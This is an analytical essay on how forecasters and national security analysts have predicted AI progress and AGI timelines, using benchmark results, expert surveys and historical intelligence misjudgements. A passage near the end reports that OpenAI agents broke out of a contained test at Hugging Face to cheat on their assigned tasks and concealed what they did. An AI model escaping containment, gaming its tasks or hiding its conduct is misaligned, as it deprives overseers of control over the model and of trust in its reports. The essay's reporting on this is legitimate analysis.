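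Epoch AI was puzzled that scores on the software benchmark stopped near 81 percent, since it had estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark in February 2026 may explain why. Of the 500 problems, OpenAI examined the 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. The forecasters may have judged the models correctly but overestimated how many of the benchmark's problems were sound.

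People who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted test scores slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Early and late forecasters often disagree about what a high score means for real work rather than how fast scores will rise. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away, disagree in this way. A correct forecast of a test score therefore does little to show which of them is right about AGI.

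### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel that forecasts AI every month. It includes AI scientists, economists and people from industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In a round held in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, during 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

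The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. The hard set had only 15, so 14 percent is about two problems and 33 percent is five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four leading models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two that no model had solved before. Experts were still wrong by five years about when a single model would reach that level, but on a test this small each problem is worth about 7 percentage points.

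In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, so most of the growth forecast for the year had already happened.

The same experts gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, which over the four years to the end of 2030 means one every 39 months. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies doubling about every 20 months. Median answers to separate questions need not fit together exactly, but the panel seems to have accepted the trend for the current year and expected it to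 slow sharply soon afterwards. Its members may turn out to be right, since METR's chart has no data for 2028. So far, though, people who forecast that AI test scores would soon flatten have a poor record.

The panel's median date for AGI is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, based on a demanding definition. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming AGI arrives this century, experts put a 25 percent chance on 2039 or earlier and a 25 percent chance on later than 2065.

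The panel's expectations of AI's impact have also risen. The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked members to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved towards the experts on this question, which they had not done during the 2022 tournament.

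The institute's report misstated one of the panel's most quotable findings. It originally said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, the most dramatic of three scenarios. As titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explains, the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The two numbers can differ a lot. If a member gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't, that member should answer 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36 percent.

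The institute corrected the wording but defended the design, because nobody could objectively score whether progress had been "rapid", whereas the panel's own vote will be on record. That is a reasonable aim, but at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did. A commenter on titotal's article added that even the "slow" scenario has household robots making coffee by 2030, which may have pulled answers upwards.

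### The drift of the survey medians

The longest-running measure of expert opinion is the survey that Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts conduct among people who publish at leading AI conferences. They ask when machines will outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. It then moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and most recently to 2042. Sarma and colleagues note that the forecast for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

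Median forecasts should normally move later, if anything, as years pass without AGI. A shift of 13 years earlier in a single year means that something surprised the respondents. The obvious candidate is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys. Part of the shift could come from who responded, because different people answered each time and those who expect AI to matter a great deal may be more likely to reply. But panels that survey the same people again, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, also find them moving towards expecting greater impact from AI.

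This drift is evidence that AI researchers used to underestimate the pace of progress, but not that 2042 is right. Their forecast has moved by 18 years since 2022 and may well move again, in either direction. None of the dates that surveys have given for human-level machines has arrived yet.

### Kannegieter's obstacles

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published in Lawfare on 2 August 2024, is a detailed sceptical reply to Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027. Kannegieter, who had worked at a machine-learning company bought by the tractor maker John Deere, identified several obstacles that he thought scale would not remove, and argued that AGI would probably take much longer than Aschenbrenner proposed. He gave figures for some of these obstacles, so his argument can be checked more closely than most.

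The main obstacle he cited was reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and his best evidence was ARC, a set of visual puzzles from 2019 that require inferring a rule from a few examples. In July 2024 the best AI score was 43 percent, against a human average of 84. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. In December, less than five months after his article, a later one, o3, scored 76 percent within the test's cost limit and 88 percent with far more computing, after training on some of the public puzzles. By 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

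Kannegieter had also cited ARC against Aschenbrenner's remark that researchers were running out of tests. He was partly right, since researchers have built harder ones. In March 2026 ARC Prize released a third version, a set of small games whose rules the player must discover. People solve all of them, and the best AI score at its release was 0.5 percent. Six months later, in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9 percent on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing a model's memory of the game.

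Arithmetic has followed the same pattern. Kannegieter reported that GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten problems right once the numbers reached five digits, because such numbers are rare in its training data. A model that can write and run a short program now does these sums exactly, and the Olympiad result of 2025 required much harder mathematics. These results don't refute his claim that models match patterns without learning the rule, but for a forecast of what AI will be able to do, it matters little whether a system multiplies unaided or with a calculator.

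He gave two further examples of missing rules. Models that had learned "A is B" in training often could not complete "B is A", and models that could write code failed when asked to make a simple change to it. The first was always weak evidence about reasoning, because a model given "A is B" in its instructions can usually complete "B is A". The second is now badly outdated, because the time horizons measured since then are mostly for changing and extending software.

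Kannegieter cited an estimate that high-quality public text could run out by about 2028, and warned that copyright suits might take some of it away sooner. That date has not come, and reinforcement learning has since made developers less dependent on text. In June 2025 two federal judges in California held that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, though Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated its copies. Kannegieter also argued that much expertise was never written down, and that some experts could not explain what they do if asked. This less noticed point has held up better. It fits METR's finding in November 2026 that models lag where success depends on judgement.

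Hallucination, his last obstacle, remains a problem for employers who need dependable work. He argued that an AI researcher that even occasionally invents facts and builds on them would soon be useless. Errors compound over long tasks, which supports his argument. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot notice its mistakes completes a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). Systems have become much better at noticing mistakes, which is one reason they can complete longer tasks. But in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed about two-thirds of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks.

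Kannegieter's article therefore did well on reliability and unrecorded expertise, and badly on everything that someone could turn into a test. He was unlucky in one respect, because he wrote that scale alone would not bring AGI in three years "without additional innovation", and OpenAI released such an innovation six weeks later. He had allowed that companies might have unpublished breakthroughs, but discounted the possibility because OpenAI's technology chief had recently suggested that its internal models were not far ahead of its public ones.

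Listing obstacles is a different method from using base rates, although sceptics often cite lists like this alongside the history of AI winters. Kannegieter and Aschenbrenner both forecast from the details of the case, but they disagreed about which details mattered. A forecaster working from precedent would have asked how long comparable obstacles had lasted once people started measuring progress on them. The answer might have been "about two years" for recent test scores and "decades, so far" for reliable work without supervision. Either would have been more useful than knowing that the obstacles existed. A list can also always grow to include another thing that machines cannot yet do, and it doesn't show how quickly the items disappear.

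### Grading *AI 2027*

The most specific forecast from the trend camp is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the story's predictions for 2025 with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A later grading raised the figure to about 75 percent.

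*AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would reach 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score at the end of that year was 80.9 percent. Faulty problems in the benchmark probably explain some of the shortfall. The scenario has AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If the whole scenario unfolded at 65 percent of the predicted pace, this would take 35 months and happen in March 2028. At 75 percent, it would take 31 months and happen in November 2027.

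*AI 2027* was too fast by a quarter to a third, but it seems more accurate than the sceptics' forecasts, which gave some of these results less than a one-in-ten chance. However, its authors graded it themselves and had to decide how to weigh a missed score against a correct description of clumsy AI assistants. The first year was also easier to predict, because *AI 2027* forecasts fairly ordinary progress until AI begins to speed up its own development. Its accuracy in 2025 therefore provides little evidence about the explosive growth it predicts for 2027.

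The group has also changed its dates repeatedly. AI 2027 is named for the year the group considered most likely, not its median, and Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. At the start of 2026, a new version of the group's model put the full automation of coding in the early 2030s, several years later than the old version had. In April the group moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, largely because time horizons were growing faster than it had assumed. In November, after METR's study inside Anthropic, it moved its date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than automated coding, to 2027.

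Forecasters can revise often and still be responding properly to evidence, but they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. This group's dates moved later and then earlier, whereas the researchers in the AI Impacts survey have moved earlier in every round. The size of the group's revisions is more troubling than their frequency. The early revision came mostly from rebuilding the model and the last from a single study that METR itself calls uncertain, so the published median depended heavily on choices that could change within months. Security planners who had set a schedule by the January forecast would have had to redo it before the end of the year.

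Forecasts on Metaculus have also moved later. For several years the median date for the first "weakly general" AI was 2026 or 2027, but by July 2026 the median of about 1,800 forecasters was August 2028. The earlier forecast appears to have been too early, but the date may be slipping partly because no one is running some of the required tests. A single system must do well on the mathematics section of an American college-entrance exam, resolve ambiguous pronouns, pass a conversation test modelled on a prize contest that no longer runs, and explore the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge with less than 100 hours of play. Current models far exceed the first two requirements, but nobody has much reason to run the other two tests. The July 2026 median for Metaculus's stricter "general AI" question, which includes robotic skills, was October 2032.

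### Test scores, revenue and the economy

People who forecast from trends have done best on measures that already had a trend. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters did worse on real-world effects, where they had less to extrapolate. The review gives their predictions for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and for the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

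| Quantity | Before 2025 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion (later corrected to $6.4 billion) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans most worried about technology | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Even respondents who expected human-level machines within a few years underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. The out-of-date starting figure explains a small part of the error. Many respondents said they had assumed revenue would keep growing two to three times a year. From the correct starting figure, that would have given at most $19 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. Respondents also overestimated how fast public concern about job losses and safety would spread.

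Forecasts of dangerous capabilities varied in accuracy. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone do serious harm, and respondents gave a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, which seems to have been correct, but the rating could also rise if models gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. Respondents gave a 60 percent chance that the rating for hacking would rise and a 65 percent chance that the rating for acting without supervision would, and both rose.

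The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models are becoming more impressive at the pace expected by people who think AGI is near, and more useful at the pace expected by people who think it is far off. The first half fits the record, but AI revenue grew faster than either group had predicted, which counts against the second. But revenue measures what customers will pay rather than how much more they produce, so economists who expect productivity gains to lag by a decade or more could still be right. None of the resolved forecasts concerns productivity, employment or growth across the economy, so the claim that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did is still untested.

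The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030, including questions on labour-force participation in rich countries, American spending on computing research, and software's share of the US economy. Other forecasts run much further out. In a May and June 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI would more likely than not happen by 2050.

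Accuracy on short-term questions does not yet show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on any risk by 2100. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, so the resolved questions hardly tested the views that set them apart.

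One question for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length on advanced AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he does, the experts will have given the correct answer nine times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the correct answer only slightly more probability than the experts did, 99 percent compared with 91 percent.

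## Why many security analysts start from base rates

Many people who write about AI for a national security audience doubt that AGI is near, and they often argue from the record of earlier alarms and promises. There seems to be no published survey of how security analysts forecast AI, so the evidence that they favour precedent comes from essays, official reports and training materials. Essayists may hold stronger views than their colleagues. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* says that policymakers tend to dismiss fears that AI could escape human control as "overblown and speculative". It cites the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where policymakers paid less attention to existential risk than at the previous two years' conferences. That is one observer's impression, but the training materials show more directly what agencies want their analysts to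 do.

### What intelligence analysts learn about base rates

The CIA published *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a well-known textbook by Richards Heuer, who had worked there for decades. In one exercise, a fighter attacks an American reconnaissance aircraft at dusk during the Vietnam War. The pilot identifies the attacker as Cambodian, and tests show that he identifies such aircraft correctly 80 percent of the time. But 85 percent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and only 15 percent are Cambodian. People tend to put the probability that the attacker was Cambodian at 80 percent.

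In 100 such encounters, 15 attackers would be Cambodian, and the pilot would identify 12 of them correctly. He would also mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese fighters for Cambodian ones. He would therefore report a Cambodian fighter 29 times and be right in 12 of those cases, or 41 percent. An analyst who has learned this lesson will treat a company's claim to be close to AGI like the pilot's report, and will first ask how often such claims have been true. Heuer's exercise gives the base rate as 15 percent, but analysts can't agree on a base rate for AGI because they can't agree on a reference class.

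Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether a government would fall or a country would leave the euro. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters. The team also gave a randomly chosen group of its volunteers a short forecasting course. Its ten lessons, abbreviated CHAMPS KNOW, included one on comparison classes, also called reference classes. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner illustrate the idea by describing a family's ages, jobs and house in detail, then asking whether the family owns a pet. A good forecaster starts with the share of American households that own a pet, 62 percent, and then adjusts for the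 details, while most people just search the description for clues.

Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that the training improved accuracy, measured by Brier score, by 6 to 11 percent. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance to something that then happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. Cutting that score by 6 to 11 percent is like having said 71 or 72 percent instead. The gain is small, but the training took less than an hour, and it probably caused the gain because the team assigned it at random.

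The study does not show how much of the gain came from comparison classes, because volunteers took all ten lessons together, including those on statistical models and unexpected events. Most of the questions also closed within a year and had plenty of precedents, unlike the arrival of AGI. Tetlock's earlier work doesn't favour precedent over trends either. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that he found no field in which his 284 experts clearly outperformed crude rules, some of which continued the recent trend. The closest test of these habits on AI is the 2022 tournament, in which the superforecasters underestimated progress more than the AI experts did.

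### False alarms and surprises

Two of the most famous forecasts that American security analysts have made about foreign weapons were false alarms. In 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, US intelligence agencies judged that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed "missile gap." By September 1961 satellite photographs had persuaded the agencies that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, and historians later put the number at about four. The agencies had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if Moscow made them a priority, which it did not. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates.

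In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By 1975 there were six, or seven counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons, and today there are nine. In 2009 the scholar Moeed Yusuf reviewed decades of such forecasts and found that most had overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. Kennedy had added the condition "unless we are successful", and the nuclear powers then negotiated a treaty against proliferation, so his warning may have helped prevent what he feared.

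Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite effect with Moore's law, which chip companies adopted as a shared timetable. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the timetable. Forecasts of AGI could become self-fulfilling by drawing in money and talent, or self-defeating by provoking governments to intervene.

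Some dangers have also arrived earlier than analysts expected. In July 1949 American agencies judged that the Soviet Union could not test an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably do so in mid-1953. It tested one on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September still gave the old dates, three days before President Truman announced the test. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviet Union to need as long as twenty years, partly because he thought it lacked uranium. But in 1944 Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. Their estimate matched the time the United States was taking, so a forecast based on that one precedent would have given almost exactly the right date. Spies inside the American project also helped the Soviet Union.

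An argument from precedent failed more plainly over Cuba. On 19 September 1962, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles there, because doing so would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". The missiles were already arriving, and an American spy plane photographed them on 14 October. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected this from the details of the case, reasoning that the Soviet Union would not have installed so many anti-aircraft missiles unless it had something valuable to protect. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later defended its logic by arguing that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had made a reckless choice that a reasonable analyst would not have predicted. Even if Kent was right, planners needed to be warned that Khrushchev might make that choice.

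| Forecast | What analysts expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, July 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | Tested in August 1949 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles, 1958 | Up to 500 by 1961 or 1962 | About four in 1961 |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, September 1962 | Unlikely | Photographed in October 1962 |
| Nuclear powers, March 1963 | Perhaps 15 to 25 in the 1970s | Six or seven by 1975 |
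| Chinese nuclear warheads, 2020 | At least double the low 200s by 2030 | More than 400 by 2022 |

The last row comes from the Pentagon's annual reports on China's armed forces. These five cases are famous, so they cannot show how often security forecasts err in each direction. In four of them, analysts mainly misjudged what governments would decide to do. The Soviet bomb is the only case in which they badly misjudged how long a determined programme would need. A security analyst who has learned from this history to distrust alarming forecasts has learned mostly about the intentions of states, which is an imperfect guide to how fast companies can improve a technology they are all trying to build.

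### Precedent

In 2026 the argument from precedent was mostly about whether AI could kill everyone, which is a different question from when AGI will arrive. The political analyst Ian Bremmer made the best-known version in GZERO Media after the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Bremmer's examples are radio, television and the scribes who attacked early printing presses because they feared for their jobs. He still expects AI to be the most transformational technology of the era, and he lists recent misuse of Anthropic's AI that the company had disclosed, including Iran's use of it to attack American ships. He calls such dangers crisis risks, meaning events that could cause panic and deaths without ending civilisation.

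Two long-standing critics of environmental alarm argue in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* that "the new risks look a lot more like the old risks" than people usually admit. The term p(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The critics say they have no special knowledge of AI and rely on years of studying predictions of nuclear and ecological disaster. They accept that software could do terrible damage without a will of its own, so their argument is compatible with a forecast of very capable AI within a few years.

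Official advice to the American government once leaned the same way. In October 2016 a White House committee agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In January 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, published *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. JASON found that AGI was a small research area that got more attention than its size or success justified, and that fears of AI as an existential threat came largely from predictions about AGI. This was a fair description of the field at the time. But five months later researchers at Google published the transformer, and the systems that people now expect to become AGI grew out of mainstream deep learning, not the small field JASON had described.

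Michael Horowitz, who directs Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn of CSET rely on a different precedent in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs. They argue that American officials who fixate on reaching AGI first neglect the harder work of putting existing AI to use in government, industry and the armed forces, which China is pursuing. Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for this view in a 2024 book, which Sarma and colleagues cite. He argues that past technological revolutions shifted the balance of power towards the countries that spread a technology through their economies, which were not necessarily the ones that invented it. This is a strong argument about what makes countries powerful, but it would apply whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050, so it provides little evidence about which date is more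 likely.

The main reply to the argument from precedent is that something new has happened. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, reprinted from an interview on the Council on Foreign Relations website, Connor Martin, a national security fellow at the council, calls the July break-in at Hugging Face "materially different" because OpenAI effectively lost control of its agents. They organised themselves to break out of a contained test so they could cheat on their assigned tasks, and concealed what they were doing. The Breakthrough Journal article accepts that the agents broke instructions and covered up cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. A forecaster of hacking ability can set aside the question of volition, because the agents broke in either way.

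Analysts who want a base rate for AGI's arrival need to look at earlier promised inventions, such as the machine translation that ALPAC assessed, rather than earlier panics about harm. Scribes feared the printing press, which already worked, so their mistaken fears are not evidence about whether engineers can build a machine that people have only forecast.

### Distrust of interested sources

Many of these analysts distrust the people making the forecasts. Lindsay (2025), a Georgia Tech scholar of cybersecurity and war, argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for Perry World House, that any discussion of AGI should begin with the incentives to exaggerate. He cites forecasts that companies will spend $3 trillion on American data centres by 2029. He argues that AI companies gain from both the promise of AGI and the fear of it, since the safety rules they ask for would make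 it harder for smaller rivals to compete, and that defence contractors and procurement offices benefit from the prospect that China or Russia might win the race. He also thinks that exponential forecasts such as *AI 2027* look precise but depend on dubious assumptions, and that this false precision helps people with something to sell.

Bremmer makes the same point about the companies' share offerings. He suggests that talk of all-powerful models excites investors, and that a call to slow down suits companies that are struggling to finance and build data centres. Some recent episodes give analysts good reason for suspicion. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that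 Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

Inflated claims matter to security analysts because governments act on what they believe. The mistaken belief in a missile gap led the United States to build more missiles than it needed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, Karl Mueller argues that a state might attack a rival it feared was about to gain a decisive advantage from AGI, even if the fear was technically unfounded.

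A source's stake in a claim is only a reason to ignore the claim. Suppose a company has a 90 percent chance of announcing that AGI is near, whether or not it is. The likelihood ratio of the announcement is then 1, and an analyst who started at 12 percent should stay there. Lowering the estimate because the company has a motive would be a mistake. The measurements that support short forecasts also come partly from outsiders, such as METR and Epoch AI, and some of the strongest warnings have come from people like Coxon, who gave up his job when he issued his warning.

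Sceptics could fairly ask the same questions of organisations outside the companies. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, also helps fund RAND's work on the geopolitics of AGI, as does Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long warned about AI. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. But a small group of funders with similar concerns has paid for much of the field, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives that could lead them to make the same errors.

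### Vagueness about the threat

Bremmer's first objection to the September warnings is that nobody explains clearly how AI would kill everyone. When people pressed Coxon for details, he suggested a synthetic virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. Bremmer also notes that people disagree about the criteria for AGI and that OpenAI's Sam Altman recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". In *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report carried by Prothom Alo, Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, which teaches military officers, calls percentage estimates of doom "absolutely unscientific". Evan Hubinger, who leads research on controlling AI at Anthropic, had just put the risk of doom at more than 10 percent over the next decade.

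Lindsay takes the objection further by finding contradictions in a book on AI that Henry Kissinger wrote with two former technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, and with Eleanor Runde. The book describes a world where leaders could not trust their best intelligence, but machines kill with great precision and certainty. Any conclusion follows logically from a contradiction, and Lindsay thinks AGI stories persuade people in a similar way. His criticism is partly unfair, because one of the passages he quotes offers alternatives, saying that humanity will either lose control of a race among many powers or submit to a single winner. Listing two possible futures is not a contradiction, although a list that covers every possibility predicts very little.

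In the same AFP report, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives more specific examples. A future AI that saw people as an obstacle might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hack early-warning systems to convince people to start a nuclear war. He stresses that these fears do not concern current systems. He also argues that people should not expect to foresee the method, since chimpanzees could not list the ways humans might wipe them out. That is a reasonable answer to demands for details, but it makes the claim harder to test, because failing to find a mechanism would not count against it.

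Vagueness matters less for forecasts of capability. Researchers could test several of the obstacles Kannegieter described in Lawfare, unlike the objection that AGI is undefined, and some of those obstacles were overcome within months. A security analyst can ask whether AI will be able to find and exploit flaws in a power company's software by 2028 without defining AGI or predicting whether AI will end the world. Past results and trends are both available for that kind of question.

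Not all scepticism among security scholars comes from base rates. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, defining AGI as a system that exceeds human abilities in every area of thought. No record of failure could justify a figure that low, since even Davidson's calendar-year estimate for 2036 is a few percent. Lindsay argues on philosophical grounds that computers cannot care about anything, and that the judgement at the centre of military decisions depends on goals, values and commitments that machines lack. If he is right, no trend in test scores matters. But his argument is an inside view, because it rests on the nature of machines and judgement, and many dangerous abilities would not require a machine to care.

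### Trends in security forecasting

Security institutions use trends as readily as anyone when they have good data. CSET and CNAS extrapolated the cost of training AI, and RAND extrapolated its electricity use. Outside AI, the Pentagon has extrapolated the growth of China's nuclear arsenal. In 2020 it put China's stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double in a decade. By 2022 China had more than 400 warheads, an increase of roughly 100 a year, and the Pentagon projected about 1,500 by 2035 if the pace continued. That projection implied about 85 more warheads a year, close to the recent rate. The Pentagon later reported that production had slowed and that the stockpile was in the low 600s in 2024. China may yet reach the projected total, but the forecasts missed both the acceleration and the slowdown.

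The volume by Kreps and colleagues includes both approaches. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable tasks that people do on a computer. He thinks it will also make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. A country planning to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once could never test the plan in realistic conditions, and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Fearon's argument relies on logic that has held since the 1950s, but it does not assume that AGI is far away. His main worry is that AGI could let small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

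### RAND's advice on using forecasts

RAND researchers have tried to make forecasts useful to planners who disagree about dates. Sarma and colleagues first rate the signals that forecasters rely on by how consistent and independent they are. These ratings do not measure how well a signal predicts the arrival of AGI.

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | AI needs compute to improve, but compute alone may not be enough |
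| Capital investment | High | Investors can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions differ and participants are unrepresentative |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New methods or tests could break the pattern |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and dates shift with small changes in assumptions |
| Economic effects | Low | Experts disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

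The high rating for forecasts moving earlier seems generous, because surveyed researchers, Metaculus users and the builders of compute models read the same news and charts. When all three groups shift their forecasts together, they may be reacting to one event.

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for instead of looking for a single best date. This can work because analysts who disagree about the probability of early AGI may still agree on whether to prepare. Suppose preparing costs one unit and being caught unprepared costs 50. Preparation is then worthwhile whenever the probability of early AGI exceeds 1/50, or 2 percent, so an analyst who accepts Davidson's 2.6 percent and one who has updated to 41 percent should both prepare. If being unprepared costs only five units, the threshold is 20 percent, and only the second analyst should prepare. Sarma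 and colleagues warn that planners can use this reasoning to justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. The reasoning also leaves out the costs of acting too early, which are spread thinly and hard to see.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants play presidential advisers. In the scenario, intelligence agencies report that China's leaders have begun a $200 billion project to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for help. Participants found that they first had to judge whether these claims were true. How aggressively they wanted to respond depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended in turn on what they meant by AGI. The scenario gave them something concrete to discuss, but they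 still had to make forecasts to use it.

Other planners look for strategies that do not depend on the forecast. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) model their approach on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AGI takes. A planner who adopts this strategy needs only a broad range of possible dates for AGI.

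For choices that do depend on timing, Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers, observable events that should make planners revisit their assumptions. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Different decisions need different triggers. The demonstration of a dangerous ability, even in a laboratory, should trigger security measures, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Policies on jobs can wait for measurable effects on employment and wages, though officials need to build the programmes in advance. Sarma and colleagues recommend continuing research and infrastructure spending whatever the forecasts.

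These analysts also warn against automatic "trip wires" that commit a government in advance to a particular response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to remain difficult for years, and government policy changed little each time. Officials struggle to choose the right threshold beforehand, and people dispute its meaning once AI crosses it. For example, OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is close to automating half of AI research. A trigger that starts a review avoids much of this problem, because officials have to agree only that something important may have changed.

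Forecasts would help planners more if they were conditional on decisions. An official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't tell whether a particular action would make it more or less likely. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to ask how the expected date would change, for example, under different levels of investment or after an agreement with China.

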